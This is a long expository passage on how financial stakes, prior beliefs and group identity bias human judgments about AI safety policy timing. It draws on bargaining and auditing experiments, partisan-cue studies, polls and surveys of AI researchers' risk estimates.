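Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave people a stake by assigning them a side in a lawsuit. A motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after a collision. The two sides read the same 27 pages from a real Texas case and had half an hour to agree on a settlement, with legal fees added every five minutes. If they failed, the driver had to pay the motorcyclist the $30,560 that a judge had awarded after reading the same pages.

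In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), players acting as plaintiffs and defendants predicted the judge's award before bargaining. They earned a reward for coming close, so a dishonest guess would have cost them money. Even so, plaintiffs' predictions were on average almost twice as large as defendants'.

An experiment that the three published with Colin Camerer in 1995 tested whether having a side changed how people read the case. Autor (2006) describes the design in the lecture slides *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Some players learned their role before they read the material, while others learned it only after they had read the material and made their predictions. The researchers expected that people would find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise a fair estimate they had already made. The results supported this, as 28%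 of the pairs who knew their roles from the start failed to settle, compared with 6% of the pairs who learned them late.

*Creating Convergence* tests a way to reduce this bias. The players were 98 business students, whose results counted towards their course grades. In the ordinary version of the game, plaintiffs predicted an award $21,783 higher than defendants did, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. Among pairs who first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap was $4,676 and 4% failed to settle. The players had read the evidence against their own side but gave it little weight until they had to write it down, as Kunda's account would predict.

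In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman asked participants to value a company from the same information, some as buyers or sellers and others as auditors working for one side. The auditors' valuations favoured their clients, both in public and in private estimates that the researchers rewarded for accuracy. An auditor who was only telling the client what it wanted to hear would have given a neutral figure in private, so these auditors seem to have believed their own numbers. In a 2002 *Harvard Business Review* article, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore reported that the sellers' auditors in one such experiment privately valued the company 30% higher than the buyers' auditors did.

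These stakes were tiny compared with a career or a fortune in shares, and the players had them for about an hour. The experiments show that a stake can bias an honest judgment, but we can't infer from them how large the effect is in an engineer who has worked at an AI company for six years.

### Seeing bias in other people

Research by Emily Pronin gives reason to doubt that people with a stake in a question can allow for it, though they often say that they know about it and have done so. In 2002, Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described several biases to Stanford students, who thought they were less susceptible to them than the average American. In a follow-up, people who had rated themselves as better than average read an explanation of how the common tendency to do so could have influenced their ratings. Most still insisted that the ratings were accurate.

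Pronin's explanation is that people check themselves for bias by examining their own thoughts. Motivated reasoning feels like ordinary reasoning, so they find no bias. But they judge other people by how those people behave and what they stand to gain, which makes bias much easier to spot.

The bargaining researchers likewise found that telling players about the bias changed neither its size nor the number of settlements. The players expected their opponents to be biased but, as Babcock and colleagues put it, "seemed to think that they themselves were immune". The law professor Dan Kahan jokes in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that the research is humbling, unless motivated reasoning leads us to notice the problem only in those who disagree with us.

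### Whether expertise protects

Evidence from several professions suggests that self-interest can bias professionals' judgment too. This weakens an objection an AI expert might raise, that students role-playing lawsuits are a poor guide to professionals.

In a 2001 study, Michael Steinman and colleagues asked trainee doctors in San Francisco about drug companies' promotions. Of those who replied, 61% said that promotions didn't influence their own prescribing, but only 16% believed that other doctors were equally unaffected. In 1992, James Orlowski and Leon Wateska reported on groups of doctors from one hospital who attended symposia at resorts at drug companies' expense. Most of the doctors said beforehand that the trip wouldn't change what they prescribed, but afterwards the hospital's use of one drug roughly tripled and its use of another more than doubled. The trips weren't randomly assigned,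 and the doctors may have learned something useful about the drugs, but they were poor judges of their own behaviour.

Auditors seem to favour their clients despite professional standards on independence. The *Harvard Business Review* article describes a study in which 139 auditors from a large accounting firm assessed five ambiguous cases. Some imagined that the company under review had hired them, and others imagined that a different company had. The first group was on average 30% more likely to find that the reviewed company's accounts followed the rules. This matters for audits of AI companies because an auditor who owns no shares in the company may still hope to be hired again the next year.

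Stark and Milyavsky summarize earlier research as showing that lawyers and law students tend to be overconfident and to judge fairness in their own favour when they represent a side. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, found a similar bias among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where each side compared its district with others that suited its position on pay. Autor points out that this was a survey, so some negotiators may have chosen their comparisons strategically. People who argue about AI also choose comparisons, and the case for early rules looks stronger if they compare AI to nuclear weapons than if they compare it to the early internet.

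Research on industry funding shows a larger pattern, but its cause is less certain. Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined studies of drug and medical device research in a 2017 review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Motivated reasoning could explain part of the difference. But companies may also sponsor trials they expect to succeed, or compare their product with a weak alternative, and neither requires self-deception.

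Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero avoided some of these problems in 1998 by studying review articles on passive smoking, whose writers all had access to the same published research. Among reviews by people with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the others. Differences in the experiments each group ran can't explain this gap, but the industry's choice of whom to hire might, and some of the writers may not have believed what they wrote.

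Experience would reduce the bias only if people noticed it in themselves and could then correct for it. Babcock and colleagues doubt that either happens often. A lawyer would have to lose many cases that seemed winnable before blaming her own judgment instead of unfair judges. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about the value of expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it is trustworthy where the environment is regular and people get plenty of practice with clear feedback. Chess players and firefighters have those conditions, but long-range political forecasters don't, and neither do people who judge when AI policies should start.

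Knowledge also gives people more ways to justify what they want to believe. Some researchers once thought that it made bias worse, but the evidence has been inconsistent. Experts are still the best source on what a model can do or how an audit would work, but their expertise does little to keep their own wishes from influencing their judgment about when a policy should start.

### The rival explanation from prior beliefs

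Many of these findings could instead arise because people who start from different beliefs judge the same evidence differently, even if they have no preference about the conclusion. Kunda traces this criticism to the 1970s, when psychologists argued that every apparent case of motivated reasoning could be explained this way. Some thought the dispute could not be settled.

A calculation shows why the objection is serious. Suppose half of all studies are sound and report the truth 90% of the time, while the other half are no better than a coin toss. A new study reports that dangerous AI is close. The engineer had put the chance of that at 10%, and a safety researcher at 90%. If both update correctly, the engineer should now think there is a 26% chance that the study is sound, and the researcher 62%. This calculation leaves out the engineer's shares, yet she still trusts the study less because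 it conflicts with what she already believed.

Showing the engineer two studies with the same method and opposite results, as suggested earlier, is not enough by itself, because an unbiased person with firm beliefs would also find more fault with the study whose result surprised them. Edwards and Smith (1996) say it is widely accepted that people examine arguments more closely when those arguments conflict with their prior beliefs. Taber and Lodge (2006) say that scientists do this too, and that it is debatable whether it is irrational. One drawback is that bad theories last longer than they should. Little (2025) proved that if researchers don't know people's prior beliefs, the answers people give could always have come from an unbiased person with suitable prior beliefs.

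The saliva experiment is open to this objection. Most participants presumably thought they were healthy, so a sign of poor health was surprising as well as unwelcome, and testing again was sensible. The objection also applies to most comparisons between AI company staff and their critics, because people with different beliefs about AI choose different jobs.

Random assignment deals with the problem much better. Participants are unlikely to have firm beliefs about one motorcycle accident in Texas before the experiment, and assigning roles at random gives plaintiffs and defendants the same prior beliefs on average. If their predictions then differ, the role must have caused the difference. Varying whether participants learn their roles before or after reading about the case also shows that the difference comes from having a side while reading.

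Another solution is to measure people's prior beliefs, as Jared Celniker and Ditto did in 2024 with political topics. They found that people rated a study's methods lower when they disliked its result, and that preferences had an effect separate from that of prior beliefs.

In a 2002 study, Erica Dawson, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan gave people a false result on a personality test and asked them to check a claim about people with that result. The task was a well-known logic puzzle, which most people fail because they look only for cases that fit the claim. When the claim implied that they might die early, about half looked for the right evidence against it, compared with around 15% of the others. Wanting to reject the claim improved their reasoning. By the same logic, an AI company's staff may be the best people to ask what is wrong with an alarming study, and safety campaigners the best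 people to ask what is wrong with a reassuring one.

Motivated reasoning is real, but it is usually impossible to say how much of any one expert's opinion comes from it. Separating its effect from that of prior beliefs also gets harder over time, because what an engineer believed before reading today's study depends partly on how she read last year's. If her wishes influenced that earlier reading, she could process today's evidence perfectly and still be biased.

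### How small biases add up

AI safety researchers have argued on their own forums that the accumulation of small biases is especially bad in their field, because a judgment about AI risk takes many steps. A person has to decide how to frame the problem, what to read, how good those sources are, what to recall later and which experts to trust, and those experts have gone through the same steps. A slight bias at each step could produce a large bias in the final answer.

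If a fair reading of the evidence would leave someone at even odds, and each of those five steps multiplies the odds by 1.2 in the direction they prefer, they end up at about 2.5 to 1, or a 71% probability. A factor of 1.1 would bring them to 62%, and a factor of 1.5 to 88%.

The framing of a risk estimate alone leaves a lot of room for motivated reasoning. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists six things that must all happen for a catastrophe and multiplies their probabilities to get about 5%, an estimate he later raised. Nate Soares's *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) lists what would have to go right to avoid one, and puts the chance of ruin above 90%. Neither structure is wrong, and nothing suggests that either man chose his to get a particular answer. But a reader who wants a low number will find Carlsmith's structure more natural,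 and a reader who has staked a career on the danger may prefer Soares's.

Experiments support some of the steps. A 2009 meta-analysis by William Hart and colleagues found that people's odds of choosing to read something they agreed with were nearly twice their odds of choosing something they disagreed with. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that bargainers took a more self-serving view of fairness when the dispute was more complex, and AI policy is far more complex than a laboratory dispute.

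The multiplication is a guess, however, because nobody has measured the total bias in a judgment this complicated. Biases at different steps may overlap or cancel out. For instance, someone who picks only articles that support their view has few opposing ones left to judge unfairly. Experts also meet opponents who point out what they have missed. The argument is still plausible for AI policy, because feedback comes too slowly to stop people from building on their mistakes.

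The argument applies both to people who worry about AI and to people who don't, though some worried researchers reply that wishful thinking is more likely to reduce concern than to increase it. Many of them love technology, hope that AI will cure the diseases of people close to them, and would be delighted to find an argument that it is safe to build. Their reply is fair for a researcher who could double her salary by joining an AI company, but less convincing for the head of a nonprofit that would have to close if the danger turned out to be small.

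## Group identity in expert and public views of AI rules

Even people with no shares, grant or public record at stake may lose the respect of friends and colleagues by giving an unpopular answer. Identity-protective reasoning is a kind of motivated reasoning in which people treat evidence in whatever way keeps them in good standing with their group. As with other motivated reasoning, they sincerely believe their conclusions.

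*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) explains why it can make sense for an individual to reason toward their group's view. Suppose a retired teacher wrongly concludes that AI models are no help to hackers. Her vote and conversations have almost no effect on AI policy, so her mistake doesn't make her less safe. But if her friends treat the question as a test of loyalty, she could lose their trust and perhaps some work by disagreeing with them. The harm comes when millions of people reason this way, because the public then takes much longer to agree on what the danger is.

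Few factual questions become tests of group loyalty. Kahan and colleagues point out that Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics work or whether mobile phone radiation is a health risk. AI rules are new enough that they may or may not become a test of loyalty.

### A party's name on the policy

Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, gave strongly liberal and strongly conservative students a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare plan. In one version, a family with one child got almost $800 a month, full medical insurance and a guaranteed job when the benefits ended. In the other, the family got $250 a month for at most a year and a half. Half the students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans backed the plan, and the other half read the reverse.

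On a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour), liberals gave the plan 5.5 on average when Democrats backed it and 3.2 when Republicans did. Conservatives gave it 5.5 with Republican backing and 2.7 with Democratic backing. The size of the benefits had no direct effect on either group's support. When Cohen asked the students what had shaped their opinions, they rated the beliefs of the typical Democrat or Republican lowest, and the details of the plan and their own philosophy of government much higher.

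Cohen had picked students with strong partisan views, and the reports quoted politicians giving reasons, so the students were reacting to more than a name. Effects in the wider population are smaller. Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, told American adults where Donald Trump and Barack Obama stood on issues such as foreign aid. This moved opinions about half a point towards the person's own side on a seven-point scale, and about half of that change remained three days later. Cohen's gaps compare one party's backing with the other's, while Tappin and Hewitt compared people who knew the leaders' positions with people who didn't. Even when halved to make the comparison fairer, Cohen's gaps are more than twice as large.

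We can't assume that the half-point figure applies to AI audits. Tappin (2023), in *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, tested 34 American policy issues and found that the effect varied a great deal between them. Voters also don't always follow when their party changes position. *Do voters follow?* tracked Norwegians' opinions before, during and after a 2014 proposal to ban street begging, and found only modest effects.

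It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from loyalty. A voter who has never read an AI bill may reasonably think that a party sharing her values has judged it as she would. When Hertz (2021) ran an experiment to check earlier work by Anthony Fowler and William Howell, people also updated their views in response to leaders of the opposing party, which is hard to explain if they only want to stay in good standing with their own. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, found that telling people more about a policy weakened the influence of party positions, while encouraging them to think harder did not. This suggests that people use party positions partly to fill gaps in what they know. A survey designer who wants opinions about audits should therefore describe the audits properly and expect little from asking people to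 think carefully.

### Whether skill makes it worse

Kahan and colleagues tested whether people who are good with numbers are less prone to motivated reasoning. They gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results from an invented study and asked what the study showed. Answering correctly required comparing proportions, and the quick ways of reading the table gave the wrong answer. Some people saw a study of a skin cream, and others saw a study of whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime.

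Numerate people did better on the skin cream problem whatever their politics. On the gun ban problem, people did better when the right answer supported their political side, by 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 among the highly numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people did the arithmetic mainly when a quick reading gave them an unwelcome answer.

This famous result, often cited to show that clever people are the most biased, has not replicated well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one independent team, in Australia, that reproduced it, six that failed to and three with mixed results. The count is a little rough, because one of the six, *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (2024), reports reproducing the effect, but without the greater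 polarization among numerate people. Another of the six, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans even on masks, vaccines and lockdowns.

Stagnaro and colleagues then ran their own test on five divisive topics, including gun control. Their 2,355 participants, about twice as many as in the original study, came from a representative American panel that one of the original researchers had accepted as suitable. More numerate people did better by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the right answer was welcome. On gun control, the less numerate half showed the larger bias, though the difference between the halves could have been due to chance.

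Identity still affected people's answers. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, and 8.1 points more likely after the researchers adjusted for prior beliefs, so those beliefs explain little of the effect. The effect was much smaller than Kahan's, and skill neither increased nor removed it. An expert who says it is too early to adopt an AI safety policy is probably better at reading a safety study than the average voter, but may favour their own side about as much.

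*Where is the motivation in motivated numeracy?* (2024) argues on philosophical grounds that, even if the original result had held, Kahan's own explanation of it would not involve motivated reasoning. In that explanation, people have a motive to reason, so they check the arithmetic behind unwelcome answers. This is good reasoning, and their only mistake is not checking welcome answers too.

### Feelings about AI

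Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, used the same kind of task to study AI. They ran two preregistered studies (with plans recorded in advance) of 1,692 and 2,464 German adults. Participants first said how they felt about AI and whether the government should regulate it more strictly. They then read a table of results and chose which of two procedures had done better.

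In the case about cars, one type completed 223 test drives without a dangerous fault and had a fault on 75. The other completed 107 without a fault and had one on 21. The second type is more reliable because it had faults on only 16% of its drives, compared with 25% for the first, even though the first had more drives without a fault. Some people saw the cars labelled A and B, while others saw them labelled "conventional" and "self-driving". Which label went with the better numbers was random. If feelings about AI predict mistakes only when the labels mention AI, poor arithmetic can't explain the link.

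| Case | Effect of feelings about AI | Effect of wanting stricter regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Processing parking permits | About 20 points more correct answers when the result was welcome, over 20 fewer when it was unwelcome | None that was significant |
| Safety of self-driving cars | Similarly strong | Mild and doubtful, because a slight pattern also appeared with neutral labels |
| Predicting whether prisoners will reoffend | Fewer correct answers when the result was unwelcome, no gain when it was welcome | Up to 15 points fewer correct answers when the result was unwelcome, no gain when it was welcome |

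Hemesath and Tepe also tested a case about AI that detects tumours, but dropped it because they had accidentally reversed some of the labels.

Feelings about AI affected how people read evidence in all three cases, while opinions on regulation clearly did so only in the case about prisoners. The finding on regulation is less certain because answers to the regulation questions were so inconsistent with one another that Hemesath and Tepe used only one question, and the effects were stronger when they tried another. In the parking study, only 52% of answers were correct, barely better than guessing between two options. People also had their feelings about AI before the study, so someone who distrusted AI may have doubted the figures instead of misreading them.

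The results didn't vary much with political ideology, so in Germany this looks more like a bias for or against the technology than loyalty to a party. None of the cases was about when to adopt a rule, but they suggest a precaution for anyone reading a study that compares an AI system with people, which is to cover the labels and decide from the numbers which side did better.

### What Democrats and Republicans say

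American polls show a party gap on AI rules, though majorities of both parties often agree. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* gives the split by party. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters whose results sheet doesn't name the pollster, is less trustworthy but includes two useful questions side by side.

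| Answer | Source | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly | Labow | 76% | 54% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | The Brighter Side of News | 77% | 53% |
| Safety matters more than innovation in AI | *Trump and AI* | 80% | 73% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI* | 4% | 40% |

The partisan gap among likely voters is 7 points when they choose between safety and innovation, and 36 points when the question names Trump. The difference is consistent with a politician's name bringing out party loyalty. But the question that names Trump is about his performance as well as AI, so the comparison can't show how adding a politician's name would affect support for the same rule.

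In the Annenberg survey, views of the government's response to AI differed more by people's expectations of AI than by party. Among those who expected its effects to be very negative, 83% said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected them to be very positive. This is consistent with the German findings, but it doesn't necessarily reflect bias, since people who expect more harm have better reason to want rules.

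Party differences over AI regulation predate the current arguments. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, which covers surveys from 2022 and 2023, found less support for regulation among Republican officials. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that Democrats in the United States and Green supporters in Germany were more in favor of moderating AI output than others were, and suggests that people follow their party leaders. The difference could also be a selection effect, with people who like regulation joining those parties.

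Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to doubt that the federal government can regulate AI effectively, a reversal of the earlier partisan gap, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The obvious explanation is that a Republican now runs the executive branch, so Democrats asked when to adopt AI safety policies may be thinking about who would be in charge.

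When the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump objected that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In a Politico poll that month, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind. Trump's voters were especially likely to value being ahead of other countries (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

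Republican voters don't seem to have abandoned their concerns when Trump objected. In AP-NORC interviews on September 24–28, after he had spoken, 54% of Republicans still said AI was developing too quickly. In early October, a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) found that most voters wanted new regulations. A smaller shift is possible, because the same people weren't asked the same question before and after Trump objected. Some Republicans could have been swayed, since 42% of those in the mid-September poll of likely voters weren't sure what they thought of his AI policy.

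Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI yet. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll on which party voters trust more to handle AI. In an AP-NORC poll, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% trusted neither.

Most of these polls ask about speed or the amount of regulation, not about a date. A Fox News poll came closer by asking about urgency. In that poll, 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But a voter could give that answer and still be content with audits in 2028.

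### Camps among experts

Experts also have named groups. A "doomer" thinks AI will probably destroy humanity, and mostly opponents use the word. An "accelerationist" wants AI to develop faster, and some people adopt that label proudly. Neither label fits an engineer who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and wants audits in 2027. The labels still affect her, because when people call pacing AI development "a doomer idea", supporting it means taking a side.

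An expert who disagrees with her group may lose more than a voter would. In AI safety, a researcher's employer, funder, reviewers and friends often belong to the same small community and read the same forums, such as LessWrong. If she concludes that audits can wait, she may have to defend that view to all of them. An engineer at an AI company who decides that pacing should start now has a similar problem with colleagues and investors. Experts' mistakes matter more than a voter's because legislators listen to experts, but the harm is spread over everyone, while the expert alone bears the consequences of dissenting.

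Josh Marshall, a self-described neophyte, wrote in Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* in September 2026 that much of the AI world was in thrall to a "rationalist" subculture preoccupied with human extinction. He offered this as an impression and added that people shouldn't dismiss the safety concerns. His caution is sensible, because knowing that people share a subculture doesn't tell us whether they share a mistake, and people can use the label "rationalist" to reject arguments they haven't read.

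Expert opinion does fall into two clusters, as a survey by the researcher Severin Field found, but conformity isn't the only thing that produces clusters. People who read the same good argument will also end up agreeing. Several observations would help to tell the two apart:

- **Who moves, and when.** If members change their minds only after a respected figure does, and before that person has given any reasons, they are probably conforming. Good arguments should also persuade some outsiders who read them without knowing who wrote them.
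- **Which opinions go together.** An argument that AI systems are hard to control should change people's views on testing and pacing. It shouldn't change their views on a tax or a senator. If it seems to, the group may be supplying a package.
- **What people say in private.** Someone who doubts the group's date only in an anonymous survey is giving in to social pressure.
- **Whether they can explain it.** A person whom an argument convinced can usually restate it and say which step is weakest.

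Even a group that formed around good arguments deserves less weight than its size suggests, because if the shared argument is flawed, everyone is wrong. When *n* experts' errors have an average correlation of *r*, their average opinion is about as reliable as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent experts. Twenty experts are then equivalent to fewer than two independent ones if the correlation is 0.5, and to about seven if it is 0.1. Nobody knows the true correlation among AI experts, but a letter signed by 20 people from one forum counts for less than 20 independent opinions.

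### Swapping the sponsor

A survey designer can directly measure how group loyalty affects views of a policy by randomly assigning people to see the same policy with different sponsors, or with none, and comparing their answers. Every version should also include who enforces the rule and what it costs, so that people have less reason to guess these details from the sponsor's name.

Suppose a pollster asks 600 Democrats and 600 Republicans whether yearly independent audits of frontier AI companies should start now. Each version goes to 200 people from each party. These are the invented percentages who say "now":

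| | No sponsor | Democratic senator | Republican senator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 66% | 72% | 58% |
| Republicans | 52% | 41% | 60% |

The parties are 14 points apart on audits with no sponsor, 31 points apart with a Democratic sponsor, and nearly in agreement with a Republican one. The result for the Democratic sponsor alone would suggest a deep partisan divide.

Changing the sponsor moves Democrats by 14 points and Republicans by 19. With 200 people in each group, chance can easily produce a gap of up to about 10 points, so smaller gaps mean little. Tappin and Hewitt's half-point effect is a rough guide for judging larger ones. If answers on the seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, a half-point shift moves about 10% of people across the midpoint. Changing the sponsor from a person's own party to the other party might double that, to 20 points. As a rule of thumb, a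 gap of 10 to 20 points is ordinary partisanship, and the no-sponsor answer is the one to quote. If the gap is above 20 points, the poll is a poor guide to what people think about the timing of audits.

A smaller gap is still worrying if it changes which side has the majority, as it does for the Republicans here, or if it is much larger than the effect of a fact that ought to matter. To test for the second problem, the pollster could tell another 200 Republicans, without naming a sponsor, that audits would take three years to set up instead of three months. If support for starting now rises only from 52% to 55%, the senator's party has about six times as much effect as the setup time.

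Asking survey respondents for a policy's ideal adoption date also helps. If Republicans' median answer were 2028 when no sponsor was named and 2030 when a Democratic sponsor was named, the sponsor's name alone would account for the two-year difference.

The pollster could also name AI companies as a rule's sponsors, but those results would need more careful interpretation. Cohen found that each party was more persuasive when it backed the plan that seemed out of character, and people may reasonably pay attention when a company supports a rule that would cost it money.

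There are rarely enough experts for a randomized comparison. If 10 experts see one version and 10 see another, chance can produce a gap of more than 40 percentage points. An adviser can instead describe the policy without naming its sponsor, record when each expert would adopt it, then reveal the sponsor and ask again. Anyone who changes their answer should be able to explain what they learned about the rule from the sponsor's name. People can also check their own judgment this way if they write down a date before looking at who sponsored the bill.

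## Comparing the answers of experts in different positions

If stakes affect judgments about timing, experts with different stakes should give different answers. The third step in weighing a judgment is to look for such differences and then ask what else could have caused them.

AI company staff and other experts can differ on when to adopt a policy even if nobody has changed their mind. In an invented example, 1,000 people finish doctorates in AI, and half of them think audits should start now. AI companies hire 50 people from that half and 150 from the other half. As a result, 25% of the new company staff favor starting now, compared with 56% of the people who went elsewhere. Hiring alone produces this 31-point gap, before anyone has received a salary or shares. A gap could also arise because company staff know more than outsiders, or because the two groups understood the question differently.

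The absence of a gap proves little either. Academics have stakes of their own, and two groups can be biased in the same direction.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest-running survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It covered 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or journals. The 2024 results came out in September 2026, so the opinions in them are about two years old. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the report on those results, describes the researchers' view in its full title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

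The 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, had a response rate of about 15% and produced the figures that people still quote most. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Although 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of that group still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

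Grace's team also tested the effect of wording. They asked a random half of respondents in which year the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half for the chance of the milestone by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. One milestone was the point at which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who named years gave this a 50% chance of happening within 17 years, while the answers of those who named probabilities implied 34 years. Because the team assigned the versions at random, differences in stakes or knowledge can't explain the gap.

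The gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations was even larger. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the dates should be close together. Wording may not explain all of the gap, because respondents who got the occupations question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Only those who got the tasks question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

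If company staff expected a milestone ten years earlier than academics did, that gap would be smaller than the one these results show between people asked to name years and people asked to name probabilities. Differences in the wording or order of questions can therefore explain a gap between groups, and are worth checking for before attributing it to financial interests. Some gaps also have no obvious link to financial interests. For example, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America.

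### An open question

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) sorted the 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories. They put only 3.4% under existential risk. The most common category was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

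The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server. Of these, 7,595 started the survey, which gives the reported response rate of 7.6%. The analysis uses 4,260 responses, or about 4% of the people invited. About three quarters of these respondents worked in universities or research organizations.

Headlines have reported both results, often with more certainty than the surveys support. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a summary by the UCL team, includes the answer "Our survey suggests not" in its title. News stories about the 2023 survey reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized that survey. People who want rules soon and people who want to wait can each cite a different survey in support without misquoting its numbers.

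### How both results can be true

Imagine 100 researchers who each think there is a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction and a 90% chance that criminals do serious damage with it. If they are asked in one survey for the probability of extinction, all 100 would say 5%, and the survey would report that everyone takes extinction seriously. If they are asked an open question in another survey about their single biggest worry, all 100 might say crime, and that survey would report that extinction is nobody's main worry.

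Answers to an open-ended question also depend on what comes to mind, so few people can mention a concern that many share. When the UCL team gave the same researchers a list of possible harms, the use of people's data without consent was among the three they ticked most often. When they answered in their own words, only 4.0% mentioned privacy and 1.1% mentioned training data.

Probability questions have the opposite weakness, because a researcher who has never thought about extinction will still give a number when a form asks for one. An answer of "5%" may mean little more than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Grace's team used four versions of the question, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods reports a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other, so one odd phrase probably didn't produce the result. However, every version presented a catastrophe and asked how probable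 it was, so their agreement can't show how many respondents would have raised the subject themselves.

The 3.4% also depends on how the UCL team drew its categories. The team counted "alignment and control", the worry that AI won't do what people want, separately at 4.0%. It also had separate categories for advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together, these five categories cover at most 12% of answers, because some answers fell into several of them. At that maximum, they would slightly exceed malicious use, the largest single category. A fair comparison would also combine the four categories about how people use AI, which cover nearly 25% of answers, so worries about users are still more common.

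The same thing happens in other surveys of experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose their three top concerns from 24 risks and also rated risks by severity. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth by severity. Part of the difference may come from who answered, since all the experts chose top concerns but only those who knew a risk well rated its severity.

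Neither survey's best-known figure is an estimate of when a policy should start. One version of the extinction question covered the next 100 years, and a 5% chance spread evenly over a century is about 0.05% a year. In the earlier model of waiting a year, that is far too low to justify acting now if the harm is 100 times the policy's yearly cost, but high enough if the harm is 10,000 times that cost. A researcher who worries most about fraud, however, may want audits immediately.

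### Questions about speed

Some surveys come closer to timing by asking how fast AI should develop, and here too the answers depend on the choices on offer.

| Survey | What the researchers answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Which speed of AI progress over five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future | About 35% slower, 27% the current speed, 38% faster |
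| UCL, 2024 | Whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible | 29% agreed, about 40% disagreed |
| A survey reported in November 2026 | Whether to slow or stop frontier AI development | More than half in favour |

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in their preprint on the 2023 survey, describe the result as disagreement. Tech Brew (2025) put the UCL figures under the heading "Slow down". But a person who wants progress a little faster than today's could reject "as quickly as possible" and still choose "faster", as 38% did in 2023.

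The newest figure comes from *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). It may reflect a real change of mind, since AI improved a great deal between 2023 and 2026. The word "frontier" could also have affected the answers, because someone may want to slow the most capable models without slowing medical software. The phrase "slowing or stopping" combines pacing with a pause, and many people judge those two policies very differently.

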